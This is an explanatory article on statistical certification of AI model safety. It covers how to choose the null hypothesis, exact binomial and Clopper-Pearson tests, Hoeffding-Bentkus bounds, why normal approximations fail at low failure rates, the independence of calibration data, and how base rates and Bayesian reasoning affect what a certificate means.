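# Controlling the probability of falsely certifying a model as safe

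## What it means to certify a model by a statistical test

Statistical certification uses a limited number of test cases to decide whether an AI model fails rarely enough to count as safe. An evaluator first sets the failure rate at which a model becomes unacceptable. The evaluator then runs the model on a sample of cases, counts the failures, and certifies the model only if a count that low would be very unlikely for a model at or above that rate. Evaluators need such a rule because they cannot test a model on every input it will receive, and a dangerous model may happen to behave well on the few hundred prompts they try. No test removes that possibility, but a well-built one keeps the probability of certifying such a model below a limit that the evaluator chooses in advance.

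### The pieces of the test

The *model* is a fixed combination of weights, instructions and settings. If a developer rewrites the instructions, the result counts as a different model for the test. A *case* is one occasion on which the model acts and somebody can score the outcome, such as a prompt and the model's answer to it. The *loss* is that score, a number from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Most safety tests use only 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

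The *risk*, written R, is the model's true average loss over a stated distribution of cases. With pass/fail scoring, R is the true failure rate. It is fixed but unknown, and the failure rate in a sample is an estimate of it. R depends on the distribution as well as the model, so the same chatbot can have a tiny R on ordinary customer questions and a large one on prompts that attackers wrote to break it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that an observed harm rate depends on the scoring rule and on how the testers try to provoke the harm, so changing either one changes the rate even if the model stays the same. A certificate therefore needs to state the distribution, the scoring rule and the testing method to have a definite meaning.

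A model is safe if R is below the *risk threshold*, α, and unsafe otherwise. *Calibration data* are labelled cases that the evaluator draws from the stated distribution. They exclude any cases used to build the model, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on and badly on new ones.

The test itself weighs two claims against each other. The *null hypothesis*, H₀, is the claim that the test tries to reject, and the *alternative*, H₁, is what remains if it succeeds:

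$$H_0: R \ge \alpha \qquad\qquad H_1: R < \alpha$$

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this pair for language models. The evaluator *certifies* a model if the test rejects H₀ and *refuses* it otherwise. A refusal means that the data were not strong enough to rule out the claim that the model is unsafe, not that the model has been found unsafe.

Either decision can be wrong. A *false certification* is a certificate for a model whose risk is at or above α. This is a type-I error, the rejection of a true null hypothesis. A *false refusal* is the failure to certify a safe model, a type-II error. The distinction goes back to *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), in which Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to convicting an innocent prisoner and acquitting a guilty one. They observed that a test can rarely eliminate both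 errors, and they left the balance between them to the investigator.

The *error level*, δ, is the cap on false certification. The whole guarantee fits on one line:

$$\text{for every } R \ge \alpha: \quad \Pr\nolimits_R(\text{certify}) \le \delta$$

The probability here comes from the random draw of calibration data, while R is fixed. The cap on this probability has to hold for every unsafe model, from one that barely misses the threshold to one that fails constantly, because the evaluator does not know how bad an unsafe model would be. A rule that worked against a typical unsafe model but certified another kind half the time would not meet this requirement. Feng and colleagues write ζ for the error level, while many statistics texts write α, so anyone comparing two papers has to check what each letter stands for.

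An evaluator could also meet the guarantee without using the data, by rolling a twenty-sided die and certifying the model whenever it showed a one. Every unsafe model would then have a 5% chance of being certified, which the formula with δ = 5% allows. The die is useless because every safe model would have the same 5% chance. A good test has higher *power*, the probability that it certifies a model with a given safe risk. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, pointed out that power is usually a function and not a single number. For example, a test's power differs between a model whose risk is half the threshold and one whose risk is a tenth of it. Neyman described the aim of the theory as first keeping the probability of the more serious error acceptably low, and then finding the most powerful test among those that do so.

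### Why the null hypothesis is "unsafe"

Scientists more often use the opposite kind of null hypothesis, which assumes there is no effect, for example that a drug does nothing or that two groups do not differ. If an evaluator follows that convention in safety testing, the null hypothesis is "this model is safe", and the evaluator rejects it only if there are enough failures to be statistically significant.

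Suppose the threshold failure rate α is 1% and the evaluator runs five prompts. If the null hypothesis is "safe", a single failure is enough to reject it at the usual 5% level, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in five prompts. But a model that fails 10% of the time, ten times the threshold, has a 59% chance of answering all five without a failure, and the evaluator then reports no significant safety problem. With fewer prompts the model is more likely to pass, and with none it is certain to. If the null hypothesis is "unsafe", five clean answers are not enough to certify the model, because a model at the threshold would produce them 95% of the time. Too little data then leads to refusal, which gives the party who wants the certificate a reason to collect more.

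Medical statisticians have warned against the same confusion for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile, if that difference existed. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The review *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that cutting the number of participants makes an insignificant result more likely without making the groups more alike.

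In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without, and the difference was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This result cannot be used to certify that the models less than double a novice's chances, because a doubling lies well inside the interval. Hong and colleagues say that the low completion rates limited the study's power, and they do not claim to have shown that the models give no help.

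A larger sample cannot give the guarantee above if the null is still "safe", although it does help against models far above the threshold. A test of "safe" at the 5% level must pass a model whose risk is just below 1% at least 95% of the time, and a model just above 1% produces almost the same data, so it passes nearly as often. A larger sample narrows the range of risks at which unsafe models slip through, but never eliminates it. If the null is "unsafe", the test instead tends to fail safe models whose risk is only slightly below α. No finite test can reliably distinguish models just above the threshold from models just below it, so the choice of null determines whether the test tends to pass the unsafe ones or fail the safe ones.

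Mathematics does not determine which hypothesis should be the null. Neyman's convention was to choose the null so that wrongly rejecting it is the mistake more important to avoid. His example was a chemical for use in food or cosmetics. Its manufacturer may most want to avoid wrongly concluding that it causes cancer, and so would test the hypothesis "not carcinogenic". A consumer would test "carcinogenic", and would want the probability of wrongly rejecting that to be very small. The developer of an AI model and the public are in much the same positions as the manufacturer and the consumer. Wrongly refusing to certify a model also harms people, by keeping a useful system from those who would benefit. But a refused developer can usually gather more evidence, whereas a wrongly certified model may do harm before anyone notices the mistake.

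Drug regulators have long used a null hypothesis that points this way in *non-inferiority* trials. These trials suit a new treatment that is cheaper or more convenient than the standard one and only needs to be not much worse. The investigators fix a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would tolerate. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) states the null hypothesis as the new treatment being worse by at least that margin, and a type-I error as a false conclusion of non-inferiority. EMA, the European medicines regulator, asks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lie on the good side of the margin. A small trial tends to fail because its confidence interval is wide and tends to cross the margin. In model certification, α corresponds to the margin, but the comparison is with a fixed number rather than a second group of patients.

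Reversing the null hypothesis protects against too little data, but not against data that obscure the difference being tested. Mo and colleagues report that if 10% of the patients in a non-inferiority trial cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the crossover makes the two groups look alike. A safety test is open to the same kind of error if the scorer misses some of the failures. The missed failures make certification more likely, and adding more cases scored in the same way does not correct the error.

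### When "type-I error" means the opposite

A type-I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, so its practical meaning depends on the null. Mallat (2017), in *Understanding the null hypothesis (H0) in non-inferiority trials*, tells clinicians that the definitions of type-I and type-II errors are "reversed" in such trials. Strictly, the definitions stay the same and the consequences are swapped, but the practical advice is sound, and readers of AI papers need it too.

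The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), for example, acts while a language model is writing. At each step, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and the method blocks any next word fragment for which that probability is below a cutoff c. The null hypothesis is that the answer would have been safe without intervention, so a type-I error is a needless intervention in a safe answer. If the classifier's probabilities were exact, and the unfiltered model answered every prompt safely 90% of the time, the paper's theorem would cap such interventions at 2.8% of the safe answers for c = 0.2 and at 11% for c = 0.5. The higher cutoff gives more protection against unsafe answers even though its type-I bound is worse, so a type-I error below 3% should not be read as a limit on unsafe answers.

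*CertClaim (2026)* presents a method for checking that a coding service runs the model it advertises. Its null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, so a type-I error is a false accusation. The cap on this error has the same "for every" form as the one above, since it must hold for every configuration the contract permits the provider to use. Kaur labels "acceptable risk" H₀, the reverse of Feng and colleagues, but Kaur's "false-certification probability" is still the quantity that matters here, the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes the test with no harmful output. The terms *false certification* and *false refusal* avoid this confusion because they describe what happened to the model, regardless of which hypothesis is the null.

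### An example with 299 trials

Suppose α = 1% and δ = 5%, and the evaluator certifies a model only if it passes n independent trials without a failure. A model with failure rate R passes each trial with probability 1 − R and all n with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. For a model exactly at the threshold, this probability is 0.99ⁿ, and the evaluator needs the smallest n that brings it down to 5% or less. It is 5.004% after 298 trials and 4.95% after 299, so the evaluator needs 299 trials. Kaur also arrives at 299 prompts.

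That calculation covers one unsafe model, the one at exactly 1%, and the guarantee speaks of all of them. The rest follow because a higher failure rate can only make a clean run less likely. The rule, 299 trials and no failures, treats different models like this:

| True failure rate R | Status | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | unsafe | about 0.01% |
| 1% | unsafe, at the threshold | about 5% |
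| 0.5% | safe | about 22% |
| 0.1% | safe | about 74% |
| 0.035% | safe | about 90% |

The chance of false certification comes close to the 5% cap only when the model's failure rate is at the threshold. A model that fails at three times the threshold rate is certified about once in nine thousand attempts. The δ in the guarantee is therefore a worst case, which the evaluator accepts because nobody knows in advance how far above the threshold an unsafe model would be.

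The lower rows show that the test often rejects safe models. A model that fails at half the threshold rate is safe by the evaluator's definition, but the test rejects it 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model must fail only about once in 2,800 cases, a rate nearly thirty times lower than the threshold. A developer who hears that a model has "failed certification at 1%" may think its failure rate is above 1%, but a single failure in 299 cases is enough to produce that result, even if the true rate is lower.

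Neyman described a design with an error level of 1% and only a 2% chance of detecting an error in the null hypothesis large enough to matter, and called it "obviously" not worth performing. The 299-trial rule also has low power for models just under the threshold, though it has reasonably high power for models far below it. To certify models just under the threshold more often at the same α and δ, an evaluator has to run more trials and allow a few failures among them.

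## Turning test results into a p-value

The 299-trial rule allows no failures, so checking it takes little more than calculating 0.99^299. An evaluator who runs more trials and allows a few failures must work out how many are too many. For any number of trials, the evaluator can do this with a *p-value*, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the calibration data. The p-value is small if a model whose risk is at or above the threshold α would rarely have done so well. The evaluator certifies the model if the p-value is at or below the error level δ.

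### What makes a p-value valid

Not every number that looks like a p-value delivers the guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, a method for testing many settings of a model at once, call a p-value valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

$$\Pr(p \le u) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

For an unsafe model, then, a p-value of 0.05 or less turns up at most 5% of the time, and one of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. The cap on false certification follows in two lines. Suppose R ≥ α and the evaluator certifies when p ≤ δ. Then

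$$\Pr\nolimits_R(\text{certify}) = \Pr\nolimits_R(p \le \delta) \le \delta.$$

The equality restates the rule, and the inequality follows from the validity of p at u = δ. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so the only difficulty is finding a valid p.

For pass/fail outcomes there is an exact one. If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability R, its number of failures follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, R). The exact p-value for k observed failures is the probability that a model sitting right at the threshold would fail k times or fewer:

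$$p = \Pr\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

With k = 0, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, the calculation behind the 299 trials. To see that the p-value is valid at any level u, let k* be the largest failure count whose p-value is at most u. (If there is no such count, the p-value is never that low and there is nothing to prove.) A model at the threshold fails k* times or fewer with probability equal to the p-value of k*, which is at most u. A model with a higher risk is even less likely to fail so few times.

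Failures come in whole numbers, so the p-value changes in jumps. In 500 trials with α = 1%, it is 0.007 for no failures, 0.040 for one and 0.123 for two. An evaluator with δ = 5% therefore certifies a model with at most one failure, and a model at the threshold passes 4.0% of the time. The evaluator can use the remaining 1% only by adding a random draw to the rule.

### The same decision from an upper bound

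Many evaluators report an *upper confidence bound* instead, a number computed from the data that is at least the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. It leads to the same decision. Hold the data fixed and compute the exact p-value for one candidate threshold after another. The p-value falls as the threshold rises, because a given low count is more surprising from a worse model. The bound U is the candidate at which the p-value equals δ:

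$$\Pr\big(\text{Bin}(n,U) \le k\big) = \delta.$$

Every candidate above U has a p-value below δ, and every candidate below U has a p-value above δ, so p ≤ δ at the threshold α exactly when U ≤ α. U can fall below the true risk R only if the p-value for the threshold R is below δ. Because the p-value is valid, this happens with probability at most δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version, in which any limit on the probability of a low average loss yields both a p-value and an upper bound.

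The U for pass/fail data is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*. Software usually computes it as a quantile of the Beta distribution:

$$U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\; k+1,\; n-k), \qquad \text{and for } k=0:\quad U = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to test control software whose internals the vendor does not reveal, such as software that manages a mobile-phone network. It certifies a controller only if U is at or below the highest failure probability the client accepts.

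*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability of harmful output and lists as a drawback that the lower end is often zero, because harmful outputs may be too rare to show up in a sample. This is a problem for proving that a model causes harm at or above some rate, but it doesn't affect a safety certificate, which uses only the upper end.

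### Scores between pass and fail

Some graders give partial marks. An answer that reveals part of a dangerous procedure might get a loss of 0.3. The total loss is then no longer a count of failures, and the binomial formula does not apply to it. The evaluator needs a limit that holds for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1. Write R̂ for the average loss in the calibration data. Hoeffding's inequality, in the tighter of its two common forms, is

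$$\Pr(\hat R \le t) \le e^{-n\,h(t,R)}, \qquad h(t,R) = t\ln\frac{t}{R} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-R}, \qquad t<R.$$

The function h is the *relative entropy* between a pass/fail test with failure rate t and one with failure rate R, which measures how hard it is to mistake one for the other. To get a p-value, the evaluator substitutes R̂ for t and α for R, and sets p = 1 if R̂ is at or above α.

The proof is short and shows why partial marks do no damage. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a low total loss:

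$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i L_i \le nt\Big) \le e^{snt}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{-sL}\big)^n \le e^{snt}\,\big(1-R+Re^{-s}\big)^n.$$

The last step holds because the curve e^(−sx) bends upward, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its values at those points. Choosing the s that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the formula with h. If every loss is 0 or 1, the last step is an equality. Pass/fail is therefore the hardest case for this argument among all losses with a given average, since partial marks can only lower the average of e^(−sx).

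A cruder version, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α, is easier to remember. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend keeping it in mind while learning the theory. It is far too weak for small risks, because it does not account for the fact that an average fluctuates less when failures are rare.

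Bentkus's inequality goes back to the binomial distribution and pays a constant factor, e ≈ 2.718, for covering partial marks as well. The *Hoeffding–Bentkus* p-value takes whichever limit is smaller:

$$p^{HB} = \min\Big(e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot\Pr\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R\rceil\big)\Big),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Picking the smaller of two p-values normally destroys validity, since it gives an unsafe model two chances. Here it is harmless. Both expressions are ceilings on the same probability, that of an average loss as low as R̂, and the lower of two ceilings is still a ceiling.

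For pass/fail losses, neither expression can be smaller than the exact binomial tail. Hoeffding's formula is an upper bound on that tail, and Bentkus's multiplies it by e. No valid p-value that rises with the number of failures can be smaller than the exact tail either. Suppose such a p-value equals q when there are k failures. A model at the threshold then gets a p-value of q or less whenever it fails k times or fewer. A valid p-value is q or less with probability at most q, so the probability of k or fewer failures, which is the exact tail, is also at most q. Bates and colleagues conclude that the exact result "should always be used" when losses are 0 or 1. With no failures, Hoeffding's formula equals the exact tail, (1 − α)ⁿ.

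When cases can receive partial marks, Bates and colleagues prefer a different bound, by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The Hoeffding–Bentkus formula uses only the average loss. If every case scores close to 0.02, the average is known precisely, yet the formula gives the same answer as if about 2% of cases had scored 1 and the rest 0. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound also uses the observed spread, through a running product that is a type of e-value. It gave the tightest bounds for every graded distribution in their simulations. All of these methods need a known maximum loss. If losses can be arbitrarily large, as with money, no useful upper bound on the average exists without further assumptions, because an enormous loss might be too rare to appear in the sample.

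### One failure in 500 trials

Suppose a model fails once in 500 trials, with α = 1% and δ = 5%. Its observed failure rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold α.

| Method | p-value | 95% upper bound on the risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.040 | 0.95% | certify |
| Hoeffding, relative entropy | 0.090 | 1.14% | refuse |
| Bentkus | 0.108 | 1.18% | refuse |
| Hoeffding, cruder version | 0.94 | 5.7% | refuse |
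| Normal approximation, estimated standard error | 0.00003 | 0.53% | certify, without a valid guarantee |

The combined Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the smaller of 0.090 and 0.108, so it also leads to a refusal. An evaluator who used it on these pass/fail results would refuse a model that the exact test certifies at the same α and δ, without gaining any additional guarantee. If the same total loss of 1 came instead from ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each, the exact tail would be unavailable and 0.090 would be the right p-value to use, at least among the formulas in the table.

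Hoeffding's formula gives a smaller p-value than Bentkus's here because there is only one failure. With 12 failures in 2,000 trials, Bentkus's formula gives the smaller value, 0.104 compared with 0.152 for Hoeffding's, while the exact p-value is 0.038. This is why the combined formula uses both.

### Why the normal approximation fails

The last row of the table comes from the method in most introductory courses. It treats the average loss as normally distributed around the true risk and estimates the standard error from the data:

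$$p = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha-\hat R}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ̂ the standard deviation of the observed losses. With one failure in 500, the estimated standard error is 0.20 percentage points. The observed rate lies 0.8 points below the threshold, four standard errors away, and the formula returns about 1 in 32,000. The true probability that a model at the threshold does this well is 1 in 25.

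Most of the discrepancy comes from the standard error. A model that fails 1% of the time has a standard error of 0.44 points over 500 trials, so the observed rate is only 1.8 standard errors below the threshold, and the p-value would be 0.036. But the formula estimates the standard error from the sample, so a luckily low number of failures reduces both the observed rate and the estimated standard error, and both reductions lower the p-value. In this example the normal rule would certify a model with two or fewer failures, and a model at the threshold would be certified 12.3% of the time instead of 5%.

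When there are no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so any threshold is infinitely many standard errors away and one clean trial would be enough to certify the model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that the corresponding interval, the *Wald interval*, shrinks to the single point zero when the data contain no events. The bootstrap, which redraws samples from the observed data to estimate how much the average varies, has the same defect in its basic form, because redrawing from a sample with no failures never produces one.

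Recent simulations show how much this matters in small evaluations of AI systems. They measure *coverage*, the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value:

- Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval covered the truth 92.5% of the time. That average includes many middling accuracies, where the approximation works best.
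- Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, looked at text classifiers that are usually right. With fewer than 50 texts, coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. The Clopper–Pearson interval always covered at least 95%.
- D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied agents that operate phone apps. The agents tended to succeed always or never at a given task, and after three attempts the Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time.
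- Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere below 100 cases.

Bowyer and colleagues, D'Oro and colleagues and Arawjo all recommend the *Wilson interval* for single pass/fail rates. It computes the standard error at the candidate risk rather than the observed risk, which removes the double counting. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. That is reasonable for reporting a model's accuracy, where a good interval contains the true value about as often as its nominal confidence level, on average over plausible accuracies.

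The cap on false certification has to hold even when a model's failure rate is exactly at the threshold, and the Wilson bound does not always ensure this. With no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 trials, while the exact test requires 299. A model with a 1% failure rate passes 268 trials in a row 6.8% of the time, so certifying it on that basis would exceed the 5% cap.

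A *finite-sample* guarantee holds at every n, including n = 20. An *asymptotic* guarantee means only that the error probability approaches or falls below δ as n grows without limit, with no indication of how large n must be. The normal p-value has an asymptotic guarantee. Its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures at the threshold, nα, so even a few thousand cases may not be enough. Suppose α is 0.01% and the evaluator runs 10,000 trials. A model at the threshold then has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the normal rule certifies every model that shows none. In simulations of up to 10,000 cases, Bates and colleagues also found that the normal bound missed its target mainly when the true risk was small, which is the situation safety certificates are meant for.

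### What the calibration data must be independent of

Every valid formula above assumes that the cases are independent draws from the stated distribution and that the data did not influence the model or the test. If either assumption fails, the guarantee may not hold, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Training on the calibration cases is the obvious way to lose the guarantee. D'Oro and colleagues built an extreme example, a one-megabyte script that repeats recorded clicks without looking at the screen. On the benchmark OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, the script completed 71.1% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the frontier model whose clicks it had copied. On a benchmark that changes the apps' data and appearance between runs, the script completed 6.9% and the model 45.7%. No p-value computed on the familiar tasks could have revealed this, because the script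 really did complete them but its success did not carry over to new cases. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly trained, and wherever its training data came from, as long as nobody used the calibration cases to build the model, which includes choosing its instructions or filter settings.

Choosing the test after seeing the results is an easier mistake to overlook. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts on each of five topics, and the model fails 1% of the time on all of them. After seeing the results, the evaluator drops the topic with the most failures and certifies the model for the other four if those 400 prompts contain no failure. If the evaluator had named the four topics in advance, the model would have passed with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%. Choosing them afterwards raises this to 6.3%, above the 5% cap, although the reported p-value is still 0.018. The evaluator can avoid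 this by fixing the topics, the scoring rule, the sample size and δ before anyone sees the calibration results, or by collecting new data for the narrower claim.

Finally, the cases must be independent. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 templates with ten paraphrases each, and a model fails on either all ten paraphrases of a template or none. A model that fails on 1% of templates then passes every prompt with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%, whereas the binomial formula for 300 trials gives 4.9%. Real cases are rarely so extreme. Anglin uses the standard correction from survey research, which divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases per group and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. With ρ = 0.1, 500 prompts in groups of ten are equivalent to about 263 independent ones.

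That correction relies on an estimate of ρ, so it loses the finite-sample guarantee. An evaluator can keep the guarantee by using one prompt per template, or by treating each template as a single case whose loss is the average over its paraphrases. That average lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding–Bentkus or Waudby-Smith–Ramdas applies, with n equal to the number of templates. For simulated environments, GS and colleagues restart the simulator in a new random state and draw new noise before each trial, so that nothing carries over between trials.

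The choice of unit can greatly shrink a sample. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a procedure for detecting faults in a simulated decision-making system, and wanted to limit how often it reports a stable fault where none had been planted. They ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes but counted the system's distinct components, rather than the episodes, as independent trials. Of the 24 components, 20 produced enough data to judge, and the procedure made no false report on any of them. The exact 95% upper bound on the false-report rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. This is below the tolerance of 0.20 they had fixed beforehand, so the procedure passed, with a p-value of 0.8²⁰, or 0.012. A single false report would have raised the bound to 0.216, and the procedure would have failed.

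Testing the same components under different demand conditions gave 54 combinations, again without a false report, and a much more favorable bound of 0.054. Zhu and Chang list that figure as descriptive only and base the decision on the 20 components. Treating even those 20 as independent draws is an assumption, because they all belong to one simulated system. Zhu and Chang therefore make no claim about kinds of component they did not test.

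## What the error level says and how to choose it

A valid p-value lets an evaluator certify models at an error level of 5%. People who see the certificate may conclude that the model has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe, but the test does not establish that. It establishes

$$\Pr(\text{certified} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \delta,$$

where the bar means "given that". Someone who relies on the certificate wants to know Pr(unsafe | certified), which reverses the condition. Suppose that every model developers submit is unsafe. The test may still certify up to 5% of them, and then every certified model is unsafe.

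The two are easy to confuse, even for specialists. In *PROSAC*, a method for certifying image classifiers under attack, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) correctly define their guarantee as a cap on the probability of rejecting "the risk is above α" when that claim is true. They then restate it "more loosely speaking" as the risk being below α with a probability higher than 1 − ζ, where ζ is their error level. Another loose version in the paper says "higher than ζ", which at ζ = 5% would be almost no guarantee. The wording does not affect their procedure, but a reader who remembers only the loose version will trust the certificate too much.

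People can make the same mistake with upper confidence bounds. The bound U is at least the true risk in 95% of the samples an evaluator might draw. But the evaluator issues certificates only when U is low, and U may fall below the true risk much more often in those samples. If the model is unsafe, U is below the true risk in every sample that leads to a certificate.

### What base rates do to a certificate

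Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. Write π for the share of submitted models that are unsafe, and suppose the test certifies each of them with probability δ, the worst case. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{certified}) = \frac{\pi\,\delta}{\pi\,\delta + (1-\pi)\times \text{power}}.$$

With δ = 5%, a batch of 1,000 submitted models might turn out like this:

| Unsafe share of submissions | Power | Unsafe models certified | Safe models certified | Unsafe share of certified models |
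|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10 | 640 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 45 | 80 | 36% |

The error level is the same in every row, but a certificate is less trustworthy when power is low, because fewer safe models pass and unsafe ones make up a larger share of those certified. Power this low is realistic. The 299-trial rule certifies a model with half the threshold failure rate only 22% of the time.

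### A regulator who sees one model once

The usual defense of error levels is their long-run performance. An authority that tests a thousand different unsafe models at δ = 5% expects to certify at most 50 of them, and it can say this without assuming anything about how common unsafe models are. Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021) note in *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks* that Neyman regarded testing as a theory of how to make decisions, not of how to change beliefs. This view suits an authority that regularly receives many submissions. A regulator who sees a single model can still say, before the test, that the model has at most a 5% chance of passing if it is unsafe. Once the model has passed, however, the regulator cannot work out what to believe about it from the long-run error rate.

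The philosopher Deborah Mayo has defended frequentist tests as a source of evidence about the case at hand. On her account, a result supports a claim to the extent that the test would probably have produced a worse result if the claim were false. She calls this *severity*. For 299 trials without a failure, the severity of the claim that the failure rate R is below r is 1 − (1 − r)²⁹⁹. That is 95% for r = 1%, but only 78% for r = 0.5% and 26% for r = 0.1%. A regulator can therefore use severity to see which claims about this model the data support well and which barely. Severity is not the probability that the claim is true, and for r = 1% it stays at 95% even if nine in ten comparable models are unsafe. A defender of severity can answer that the other models are not evidence about this one.

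A Bayesian objects that the regulator has to decide whether to allow this model, and that the decision depends on how likely it is to be unsafe. The regulator should therefore start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for R that expresses beliefs before the test, and update it with the data. The answer can depend heavily on the prior. After 299 clean trials, a regulator who started out believing that all failure rates from 0 to 100% were equally likely is 95.1% sure that R is below 1%. With that prior, the loose reading of the certificate is about right. A regulator who started out believing that the rate was either 0.5% or 1%, with equal probability, is 82% sure that it is 0.5%. If the same regulator had put a 90% prior probability on the 1% rate, they would be 33% sure that it is 0.5%.

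Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a middle course, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They argue that requiring a complete prior adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify, and that these matter most when the data contain few or no failures. Instead, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some target. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method reports the lowest probability of safety that any of them gives after the test.

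Write θ for the assessor's confidence that R is at or below a target ε, where ε is stricter than the threshold α. After n trials without a failure, the worst prior puts all the confidence θ exactly at ε and everything else exactly at α, so

$$\Pr(R<\alpha \mid \text{data}) \ge \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-\alpha)^n}.$$

Suppose the unsafe threshold is a failure rate of α = 1%, the target is ε = 0.1%, and the model passes 299 trials without a failure. An assessor who began 80% confident that the model meets the target can now claim at least 98% confidence. One who began at 50% can claim 94%, and one who began at 10% can claim only 62%. The target has to be stricter than the threshold because a model that meets a 1% target might have a failure rate of exactly 1%, which counts as unsafe.

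Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on history, such as the share of similar, similarly verified systems that later proved free of safety faults. A new kind of AI model may have no such history. The worst-case prior also depends on the question being asked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes this conservatism as "relative, not absolute". For the assessor who began 80% confident, its formula gives at least a 33% chance that the model gets through its next 1,000 uses without a failure. The prior that produces this figure puts the remaining 20% at a failure rate of about 0.26%, not 1%. A model with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test, and a much lower rate would do little to reduce the chance of getting through the next 1,000 uses.

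For a regulator with one model, the conservative Bayesian figure is the most direct answer of the four, provided that the regulator can defend θ. If not, it is better to report the error level and the severity than a posterior probability based on a guess. All four figures also assume that the test's assumptions hold. For example, an error level of 5% accounts for bad luck in sampling but does not include the chance that the scoring rule misses the harm that matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates the probability in a safety claim from confidence in the argument for it, and notes that a developer making a stronger claim may have to accept lower confidence in the supporting argument.

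### Setting the levels by the costs of mistakes

No theorem shows that 5% is the right error level. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion research, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's examples of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts, which accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent.

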